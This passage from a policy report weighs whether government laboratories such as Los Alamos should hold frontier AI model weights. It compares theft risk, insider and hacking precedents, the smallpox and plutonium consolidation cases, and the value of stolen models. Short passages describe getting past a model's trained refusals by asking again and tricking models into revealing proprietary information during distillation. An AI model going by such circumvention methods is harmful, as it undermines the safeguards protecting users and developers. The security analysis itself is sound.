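The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in widely used security standards, including the federal catalogue of controls on which the SL5 draft builds. These standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but AI training also sends huge amounts of data between machines inside it. The networks that join AI chips have no points where a defender could inspect this traffic. The standards also give too little guidance on checkpoints, the portable copies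 of the model that developers save during training. The study covers sites that train models, so parts of it apply less to a laboratory that only runs one. However, any laboratory that retrains the weights will produce checkpoints.

The size of the weights also gives defenders much less of an advantage at a supercomputing centre. Weapons simulations routinely produce enormous files, so a two-terabyte copy between machines might not stand out. Los Alamos keeps much of its data on magnetic tape, and a single modern cartridge can hold 18 terabytes, enough for nine copies of a two-terabyte model. A routine backup could put the weights on a tape small enough to carry in one hand.

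The laboratory's history suggests that its own users pose a real danger. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the first plutonium bomb. In the 1990s the weapons scientist Wen Ho Lee copied files with nuclear weapons codes from the classified system to an open one and then to portable tapes. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defence information, and the government never showed that he had given the files to another country. In October 2006 police found classified documents on a portable drive in a Los Alamos home they were searching in a drug investigation. A contractor's employee who was scanning old files had taken the documents home.

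The Energy Department's inspector general found that, in the 2006 case, the laboratory had left computer ports open that its own rules should have closed. Los Alamos has had years to fix this, so the same method may no longer work. But an air gap would not have stopped any of these three people, because they already worked inside, and the last two carried data out on ordinary storage devices.

A laboratory could adapt its classified network to protect weights better without weakening the outer defences. It could put the model on dedicated machines behind a link with a capped data rate, ban tape backups of the model and require two people to make any copy. These steps would cost much less than building an SL5 site from nothing, which is a good argument for using an existing laboratory, but they only help if they are in place before the weights arrive.

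### Classified machines and open-science machines

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are of two very different kinds. Most do mainly open science, and their largest supercomputers serve outside researchers, who win computing time through public competitions and log in over the internet. The department's centre in Berkeley has about 10,000 users. The weapons laboratories have classified machines, but they have open ones too.

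| | Classified machine | Open-science machine |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Isolated network | Reachable over the internet |
| Users | Cleared staff, mostly from a few laboratories | Researchers from universities, companies and other countries |
| Publication | Results usually stay secret | Results usually appear in public |
| Likely effect on the risk of theft | Small if the site also controls its own users | Closer to that of an extra commercial site, and possibly worse |

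According to the Senate intelligence committee, the national laboratories also gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Most were presumably ordinary scientists, and this openness is good for research, but it makes open laboratories a poor place to keep files that a foreign intelligence service badly wants.

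When Venado moved from an unclassified network to the classified one, several open research projects lost access to it, which is one reason for the two new machines, Mission and Vision. Vox reports that one is for weapons research and the other for less classified science. Both will belong to the same laboratory, come from the same manufacturer and use the same family of chips, so an agreement that only allowed "Los Alamos" to hold a model would not settle the most important question, namely which machine could hold it.

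The Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up science with AI, will probably rely heavily on open machines. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme, covering fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Much of that work involves universities and companies. The official who described the programme's computing platform at NIST's workshop came from the office that funds the department's open supercomputers. Some Genesis projects concern national security and could run on classified machines instead. As an earlier section described, CSIS is worried about the programme's partners.

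Proposals to give laboratories weights for safety research face the same choice between open and classified machines. Tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon need classified machines, because the questions and correct answers are secret. Most interpretability research does not need them, and the people who do it mainly work at companies, universities and non-profit groups and lack clearances. An open machine would make it easy for them to take part but would give up most of the security that justified using a laboratory, while a classified machine would keep that security but exclude most of the field. Supporters sometimes describe the security of a classified machine together with the research community of an open one, but no existing site offers both.

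### Two intrusions at the nuclear security agency

Los Alamos has held o3 for about 19 months without any publicly known theft. That is weak evidence of security, because a site with a 10% yearly chance of theft would still have about an 85% chance of going 19 months without one. The longer record of the agency that oversees the laboratory is better evidence.

In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the intruders chose a much smaller number to explore. They went unnoticed for months. Politico reported in December 2020 that the Energy Department had found suspicious activity on networks at the NNSA, Sandia and Los Alamos, among others. A department spokeswoman said the malicious software had stayed on business networks and not affected the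 department's essential national security functions.

The second case began in July 2025, when hackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to attack organisations around the world. Microsoft linked the attacks to three groups based in China. The Energy Department confirmed that the NNSA was among the victims but said the attack affected very few systems, partly because the department had moved most of its work to Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaw. Bloomberg reported that no classified information was known to have been compromised.

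Both cases support the claim that air gaps work. Capable foreign services got into the agency's office networks through software that it shared with thousands of other organisations but, as far as has been reported, didn't reach its classified systems. The same attacks are a reason not to store weights on the laboratories' open systems, because an intruder who had reached a business network at Los Alamos would have been much closer to an open supercomputer than to a classified one.

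The official statements deserve some caution. The department made them within days, before a full investigation could have finished, and it had good reason to reassure people. It would also probably not announce that a foreign service had entered a classified weapons network. Both attacks came from outside, so they do not show how the laboratories handle a dishonest employee.

### The Shadow Brokers

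The NSA's experience is the strongest evidence that a government agency can fail to keep valuable files safe. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released a batch that included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

Other governments used the tool within weeks. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

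Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. An insider may have taken them, or an NSA operator may have left them on a machine outside the agency where somebody else found them. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using some of the same tools since at least March 2016, possibly after capturing them when they were used against its own side.

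A hacking tool has to leave the building to be useful, and the target may capture it, but weights can stay on one machine for as long as the laboratory has them. If the tools escaped in use, the case is weak evidence about the risk to a copy that never moves. If an insider took them, it is further evidence, like Snowden and Vault 7, that secret agencies lose files to their own staff.

In either case, most of the damage fell on hospitals, shipping companies and factories in other countries, not on the agency that lost the tools. A laboratory that lost a model with strong hacking abilities could cause similar harm to others, so the level of risk it considers acceptable may be too high.

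### What auditors have found

In September 2022 GAO examined how the NNSA and the contractors that run its laboratories and other sites manage cybersecurity, and found that neither the agency nor the contractors had fully put in place a strategy for continuously monitoring their systems. Three of the seven site contractors did not think their contracts made them responsible for checking their subcontractors' cybersecurity, a gap that would help an attacker who works through suppliers.

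GAO's report of May 2023 on the Energy Department's insider threat programme matters more for model weights. The department set up the programme in 2014. More than eight years later it had still not carried out seven of the required measures, although independent reviewers had given it almost 50 findings and recommendations. GAO also found that the department had not clearly defined what its contractors had to do. Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories, including Los Alamos, which is managed by Triad National Security.

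The Energy Department's inspector general reviews the department's unclassified systems every year and has repeatedly found unpatched software and weak access controls. These reviews apply directly to the open-science machines but are only indirect evidence about the classified ones, for which detailed results are mostly secret.

GAO's audits do not show that the laboratories are less secure than commercial developers, which publish no comparable audits. But the weaknesses GAO describes involve monitoring, subcontractors and insiders, the areas where an air gap helps least. Before sending weights, a developer could reasonably ask a laboratory to show that it has fixed these weaknesses on the machine that will hold the files.

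## Adding a copy compared with replacing a less secure one

A government laboratory with gaps in its monitoring could still be a safer place for model weights than the site that would otherwise hold them. Supporters of government custody therefore argue that it can lower the overall chance of theft. By the replacement formula given earlier, they are right if the laboratory's copy replaces a less secure one, which is either deleted or never made. If all the other copies remain, the laboratory can lower the overall chance only indirectly, by making the other sites safer.

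### When the older copy goes away

Moving an agency's work into a laboratory does not always remove a copy of the weights from somewhere else. If the agency has been using a model through a commercial service, the service will keep its copy because thousands of other customers use it too. But if a contractor has been running a separate copy for that agency alone, nobody needs that copy once the work has moved.

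| Arrangement | What happens to the other copy | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| An agency moves its work from a contractor's dedicated machines to a laboratory | The contractor can delete it | None, if the contractor does so |
| An agency moves from a shared commercial service to a laboratory | The service keeps it for other customers | One more |
| Several agencies share a laboratory's copy instead of each getting their own | Nobody makes the separate copies | Fewer than there would have been |
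| A developer runs a special version only in a classified facility | The developer has to delete the copies left from training | One copy of that version, while the public model stays where it was |
| A laboratory receives a model that the developer sells or plans to sell | The developer keeps it | One more |
| A developer retires a model and moves its archive to a hardened site | The developer can delete it | None, if the developer does so |

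OpenAI kept selling o3 after Los Alamos received it, so the laboratory's copy was an additional one. But scientists from Livermore and Sandia also use Venado, the machine that holds the Los Alamos copy. If their laboratories would otherwise have asked for their own copies, sharing Venado avoided two more.

An agency that wants the weights has a reason to say it would otherwise have put them somewhere less secure, and this claim is hard to check because the other copy was never made. An official could ask for evidence, such as a funded plan for a commercial copy that the agency will cancel.

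Models hosted only in a classified facility are rarer than they may seem. A version made for the government presumably shares most of its abilities with the public model it came from, so a thief could get most of the value by stealing the public one. The developer also has to train the model somewhere. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* describes how AI companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, partly to speed up their own research. For a classified facility to be the only holder of such a model, the developer would have to give up one of its most useful tools.

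Retired models may be better candidates for replacement, since nobody has to keep them online. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could keep that promise by storing an encrypted archive in a hardened facility and deleting all other copies.

Current American policy will probably add more copies than it removes. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He told the agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, to plan high-security computing facilities, and to set up model exchanges "accessible across multiple enclaves". That wording allows an exchange either to serve many agencies from one copy or to put a copy in each enclave.

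Trump also ordered that no company should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies can try to secure this by contract, but they would be more certain of it if they held the weights. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. A lot of their work could therefore move to government sites, but much of it may now run on services that would keep their copies of the weights after the move.

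DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new models and that a senior official there wants access to "all" of them. Access can be remote, but any weights the NSA received for testing would be additional copies.

### Help for the developer's own sites

Supporters also argue that a developer that works closely with the government may get warnings and expertise that it could not get elsewhere. These would protect all of its copies, even if it deletes none of them.

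In Memorandum 11, Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form security partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly hackers attack the company, help with vetting staff, joint research, and better physical and cyber security at data centres. By early December there seemed to be no public account of which companies had joined or what they had received, so it is too early to credit the programme with any improvement.

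The legal basis is a slightly older law, the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), which required the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states and allowed it to share classified versions with companies. The NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the office, formerly called the AI Security Center, that is responsible for working with industry.

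Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, proposes a more ambitious plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A national programme would spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and intelligence support. Nevo wants the government to have these tools ready even if nobody uses all of them immediately.

Two parts of the plan would help existing sites directly. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen insider logins. The owners would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. Intelligence agencies would also collect information on plans to steal or sabotage AI, and give key company staff clearance to receive it.

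The proposed construction could add copies of the weights or replace existing ones. Nevo thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He suggests that the Defense or Energy Department first build small sites that run models but do not train them. These could also serve as "emergency" facilities for a model that turns out, after training, to need much stronger protection. Moving a model there would lower the risk of theft only if the developer deleted the copies left behind, which might mean withdrawing a product from sale.

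Later, the government would build and own full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and private partners would help operate them. If developers trained and ran their models there instead of in their commercial data centres, the new centres would replace less secure ones on a very large scale. If developers kept their commercial data centres as well, the new centres would hold additional copies.

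The existing sites would not have to improve much to make up for one hardened laboratory. In the earlier example of five 3% sites and a 0.5% laboratory, a cut to 2.5% at one site was enough. If all five improve equally instead, the overall chance stays the same when each reduces its own yearly chance of theft to p, where:

(1 − p)⁵ × 0.995 = 0.97⁵

This gives p ≈ 2.9%. The five sites would have to prevent only about one in 30 of the thefts they would otherwise suffer. If the newcomer were an ordinary site with a 3% chance of theft, each existing site would have to get down to about 2.4%, a reduction of a fifth. The required reduction is roughly the newcomer's chance divided by the sum of the existing chances, so it gets larger as the existing sites become more secure. If all five were already at 0.5%, adding the laboratory would again require a reduction of a fifth.

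One good warning could plausibly prevent more than one theft in 30, though nobody has measured this. The calculation supports custody only if the developer would not otherwise have received the warning, and the argument for that is weak. Memorandum 11 offers help to "willing" companies and does not ask for their weights in return. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites as precedents the government's classified briefings for operators of critical infrastructure and an Energy Department programme for electricity companies. Neither requires the government to operate the infrastructure itself. Wentz's essay for CSIS also proposes treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they receive threat intelligence and help after attacks.

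Supporters can reply that a formal offer is different from close attention. An agency that uses a model for secret work has its own reason to protect the developer, since a spy with the same weights could search them for weaknesses to use against the agency. Some government help also depends on legal status, such as the free security services the NSA offers to companies with defence contracts. But a contract for remote use would create most of the same interests and the same status, so handing over a copy probably adds little.

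Closer cooperation also creates new things to steal. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A foreign recruiter could use a similar file on AI company staff to learn who has access to the weights and who has debts. A government test attack would also produce a list of weaknesses that could be stolen. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study, notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

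The help also depends on companies telling the government about their security problems. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. An intelligence service might have been able to check that judgement.

The laboratory could still have its copy of the weights after the cooperation that justified it ends. Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. The memorandum does not require agencies to delete the weights when a contract ends. A developer that lets the laboratory hold a copy in return for security help should probably write a deletion date into the contract, with an earlier date if the help stops.

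### How 75 smallpox laboratories became two

Health officials faced a similar problem when they eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. The disease was disappearing, but laboratories around the world still had the virus in their freezers. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's history of the campaign, gives the following numbers of laboratories known to hold it:

| Date | Laboratories |
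|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| December 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| From early 1984 | 2 |

Other counts differ slightly. Tucker, in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*, gives 74 for 1975, while the medical article *Smallpox* starts from 76.

The World Health Organization began this effort in 1976. The accident that people usually associate with it came in 1978, when smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and infected two people, one of whom died. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book on the case, describes a small, underfunded group working in inadequate rooms on research with a doubtful rationale. The death and the 1980 declaration that smallpox was gone gave other laboratories a strong reason to destroy their stocks or send them to a better-protected site.

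Many of the last holders, including holders in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, sent their stocks to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. The CDC already had the virus, so each transfer removed a custodian without adding one. South Africa kept its stock longer because it feared that political isolation would leave it unable to diagnose a new case. It destroyed the stock in December 1983, after a British scientist supplied cloned fragments of viral DNA, which were enough for diagnosis but could not replicate.

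The policy reduced the number of sites from 75 to two and improved their average security at the same time, so it doesn't show which change mattered more. Opponents of further copies can rightly cite the reduction in sites. Supporters of government custody can rightly answer that the remaining two were state laboratories with high-security containment, and that the fatal accident happened at a poorly equipped university.

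The Soviet case weakens the supporters' argument. The second official repository was in Moscow, where physical security was poor. In 1994 Russia replaced it with Vector, a more remote research centre in Siberia, moving the virus without prior approval from WHO. But in 1992 a defector from the Soviet weapons programme had told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced tons of smallpox virus as a weapon and that Vector had taken part. Physical security at the site did not make the state that ran it a trustworthy custodian. Tucker also mentions the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

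The official count of two sites was also wrong. On 1 July 2014, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff were clearing out a laboratory at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when they found 327 unclaimed vials in cardboard boxes in a cold room. Six were labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus, according to FDA (2016). Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* reported that one sample was about 60 years old and contained smallpox DNA. The CDC later grew live virus from two of those six vials.

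The vials had sat on a government campus throughout WHO's effort to count and reduce the stocks. A forgotten backup of model weights would be just as easy to miss, and a count of official custodians would not include it.

The plans to destroy the last smallpox virus stocks show how temporary custody can become permanent. In 1990 a WHO committee recommended destroying them by the end of 1993. WHO's members later moved the date to June 1999, then in 2002 postponed destruction indefinitely so that research could continue. Both repositories still exist, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists WHO inspections at Vector in November 2025 and in Atlanta in April and May 2026. No comparable outside body regularly inspects the holders of frontier model weights.

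### Moving plutonium and enriched uranium to fewer sites

The United States has also concentrated its weapons-usable nuclear material in fewer places. Officials divide the material into categories by how easily someone could make a weapon from it. The top two categories need the strongest protection, and a few kilograms of plutonium metal are enough to fall into the first category.

In the mid-2000s, seven sites run by the NNSA held material in those categories. Sandia's main site in New Mexico finished removing its material in early 2008, and Livermore finished in September 2012. That left five sites: Los Alamos, the Nevada test site, the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, Savannah River in South Carolina and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. Livermore may still work with smaller amounts.

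Livermore is in a suburb, which makes it hard to defend. In May 2008, Time magazine reported that mock attackers in a security exercise there had reached the simulated nuclear material. The NNSA had already started to remove the real material, just as WHO had started to reduce virus stocks before the Birmingham accident. By the end of 2005, Los Alamos had also cleared the most dangerous material from a research area at the bottom of a canyon, sending much of it to a purpose-built facility in Nevada, but it kept its main plutonium building.

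Governments did the same internationally. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan to Y-12. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from more than 50 in the early 1990s to 22 by 2018.

These moves support the argument that a hardened state site can lower the total risk. The uranium from Kazakhstan was almost certainly safer in Tennessee. But Sandia and Livermore were government weapons laboratories with guards and cleared staff, and the NNSA still decided that they should not hold this kind of material. Opponents can fairly say that the agency did not consider hardening a site enough to justify keeping the material there.

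Concentrating the material also meant that a thief who defeated the protection at a remaining site could take more than from any of the old ones. The building that peace activists reached at Y-12 in 2012, for example, was a new one built to hold the complex's enriched uranium in one place. Concentrating model weights doesn't have this drawback, because each copy is complete and a thief gains no more from a site with five copies than from a site with one.

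### Why weights are harder to consolidate

Shipping plutonium reduces the stock at the site it came from. When Livermore sent its material away, guards could watch the containers leave, and the receiving site could weigh what arrived. Transferring weights copies them, so until someone deletes the original, both the sender and the receiving laboratory have them. Moving the plutonium automatically replaced one holding with another, whereas an AI developer has to delete its own copy as a separate step, often against its commercial interest.

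Theft of weights is also harder to detect than theft of nuclear material. A missing container leaves a gap in the inventory, though even nuclear accounting is imperfect. In 1996 the Energy Department reported that it could measure 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than its records listed, a gap of about 2.5% of all it had produced or acquired. The department attributed this mostly to measurement errors and material stuck in equipment. An inventory can't reveal a theft of weights, because the original is still in place. Only records of who read the files, or of what left the network, can show that somebody took a copy.

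The smallpox virus is a closer comparison because a scientist could smuggle out a tiny sample, grow more of it elsewhere and leave the freezer looking untouched. Tucker concludes that even if both repositories burned their stocks, nobody could prove that a sample had not left earlier. He adds that WHO had neither the authority nor the ability to verify what countries did in the 1980s, so the reduction to two sites depended on their good faith.

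Believing a contractor that says it has deleted its copy of the weights requires the same kind of trust. Destroying the drives in front of witnesses proves only that those drives are gone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. When one site replaces another, the old site's controls therefore matter most before the move. Its claim to have deleted every copy is believable if it logged each one from the day the files arrived. But if its staff could copy the weights freely, no final inspection can show that no copies remain, and weak sites like this are the ones that replacement is supposed to remove.

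The two precedents also involved materials that hardly anyone needed. No paying customers depended on smallpox virus, and Livermore could move its largest plutonium experiments elsewhere. But a developer earns money from a frontier model by running it in data centres that have to stay online. Adding a laboratory while those data centres keep running is more like opening a well-guarded 76th virus collection than reducing 75 collections to two.

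## What a stolen copy is worth and for how long

A thief gains from stealing a model only if it can do things that other available models cannot. The risk of proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous abilities to people who lack them, is therefore:

chance of theft × (what the thief can do with the stolen model − what the thief could do without it)

OpenAI's o3, the model at Los Alamos, shows how little a stolen copy can come to be worth. OpenAI released it in April 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model anyone can download, performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Someone who stole o3 from Los Alamos today would probably get a weaker model than the free one, unless the laboratory has trained o3 further on secret data.

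### Downloading a model instead

The open-weight gap is the time by which the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on an index of general ability. For each major open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December, when K3.1 Pro still led the open models.

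Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Gaps measured on public tests may be too short, because tests that developers cannot see in advance tend to show longer ones. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on these private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compared the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

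| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | The best at each date since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months at release |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months at release |
| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

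CAISI found a shorter gap in cyber than in general ability, while Epoch AI found the reverse, so the difference between the two is less certain than it may appear from the table. Reasonable current figures for the gap are three months for general ability and six to seven months for cyber.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The news site CyberScoop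 quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

MeriTalk reports that the companies spread their requests over cloud platforms and resellers to make them harder to detect. In April, a White House official had already accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and tricking models into revealing proprietary information (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

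Distillation makes theft less necessary for a company that wants a good general model. It is a poor substitute for stealing an unreleased model, because outsiders can't send questions to a model that hasn't been released. Distillation may also transfer dangerous skills badly, since closed models refuse many of the questions whose answers would teach those skills. The technology site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at exploiting software flaws.

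### Stealing the know-how

Spies can also steal the methods that developers use to build models. In its July 2026 study of such "algorithmic insights", RAND estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is training models on human feedback. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have made each model they trained later much more useful.

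A method also loses value over time. RAND thinks its "shelf life" can range from weeks to years, depending on how soon others discover it or find something better. The thief needs the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

This comparison somewhat favours adding a laboratory. A site that receives only a finished model holds little of the developer's know-how, so a spy would get less by breaking in there than by breaking into the developer, although RAND notes that the weights reveal some of the methods behind them. A laboratory that also asks for training code or a record of how the model developed would hold much more of the know-how.

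### How the value of a theft decays

Suppose open models match every closed model 90 days after its release, and a laboratory has a 3% chance per year of having its copy stolen. The laboratory could hold the copy for the 30 days before release, during a government review, or for a year from release.

The year is about twelve times as likely to bring a theft. But a thief who takes the model during the review stays ahead of open models until 90 days after release, which on average gives a lead of 105 days. After release, a theft on day 60 gives a lead of only 30 days, and a theft after day 90 gives none. If a theft is equally likely on any day of the year, the average lead is:

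(90 × 90 ÷ 2) ÷ 365 ≈ 11 days

The expected lead is the chance of theft multiplied by the average lead. The table also shows results for a gap of 200 days, roughly the figure for cyber.

| | 30-day review before release | One year from release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 0.25% | 3% |
| Average lead with a 90-day gap | 105 days | 11 days |
| Expected lead with a 90-day gap | 0.26 days | 0.33 days |
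| Average lead with a 200-day gap | 215 days | 55 days |
| Expected lead with a 200-day gap | 0.53 days | 1.64 days |

With a 90-day gap, the month of review carries nearly four fifths as much risk as the year after release. This comparison understates the risk of the review because it counts every day of the lead equally, while the thief's advantage is largest at the start and shrinks as open models improve. If the advantage shrinks steadily, a lead twice as long is worth four times as much, and the month of review becomes about 1.4 times as risky as the year after release.

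When the thief's lead is counted simply in days, receiving a copy late also lowers the risk more than deleting it early. If a laboratory receives its copy 60 days after release and keeps it for a year, the expected lead falls to a ninth of the original figure. Deleting the copy after 90 days instead of a year makes no difference, because by then the stolen copy offers a thief nothing that an open model doesn't.

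### Why the average gap can mislead

An index averages many skills, so it may not reflect what a copy is worth to a thief who wants only one. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026. That month, British and American government testers found that it performed "significantly below" the newest closed models on cyber tasks (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

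Easy tests can hide such differences. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on problems from a mathematics competition, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 97.7%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. An index that gives much weight to tests that every model does well on will understate the gap on the hardest tasks.

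The average can also overstate what a thief would gain. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, though it trailed both on ExploitBench. Someone who wanted a model only to find known vulnerabilities would have had little reason to steal Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

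Some abilities appear suddenly. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a study by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes a test of long cyberattacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model, did so that summer. In the months between, a stolen closed model could have done something that no open model could, however much the user spent on running it. UK AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

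Developers of open models may also hold back dangerous abilities. Moonshot removed security-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). If others do the same, open models could stay behind closed models in hacking even after they catch up in everything else, and stolen closed models would keep their value for longer.

### Why a study copy may be worth more

A government that wants to find a model's dangers before its public release needs the model early, when it is most valuable to a thief. It may also want versions the developer would never sell.

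CAISI tested several closed models through cloud services, so it did not need a copy of the weights. It switched off the system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. These safeguards are filters separate from the weights, so a thief who steals even the ordinary version escapes them. CAISI left in place the refusals trained into the weights, but a laboratory might ask for a version without them to study the full range of a model's abilities.

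Such a version would save a thief some work, though probably not much if the thief is a state. Trained refusals are a weak barrier. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, UK AISI got past the refusal by asking again. An amateur who bought or downloaded a leaked copy would benefit more.

Intermediate versions from training may be more valuable than the released model. Maier reports that a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without removing security data solved 90.5% of Moonshot's exploit-writing tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81.0%, failing about twice as often. Researchers who want to know where a dangerous ability comes from would need both versions, but a thief would prefer the one Moonshot kept private. A series of versions from different stages would also give a spy clues to the developer's training methods. The open-weight gap is a poor guide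 to the value of such copies, because an open-weight equivalent may never appear.

### What a thief can do with the weights

A thief also needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, and at one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes of chip memory. NVIDIA's H200, one of the chips CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes, so a thief would need at least 20 of them, and more likely 24, in three servers of eight. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, 24 would cost about $52,000 a month.

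A successful criminal group could afford that, or could use stolen cloud accounts, but its one running copy could serve only a limited number of users at a time. Even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its own model, Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

Criminals also have a cheap alternative to stealing weights. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six releases of Firefox. The model turned security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A group that can do this with a free model gains from a theft only where the free model fails. The larger danger is that the group publishes or sells the stolen weights, which would give the same abilities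 to people who could never have stolen them.

A rival state has far more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States. That is a small share for competing with American companies, but more than enough to run many copies of a stolen model, retrain it and use it for secret work that an American provider would otherwise see.

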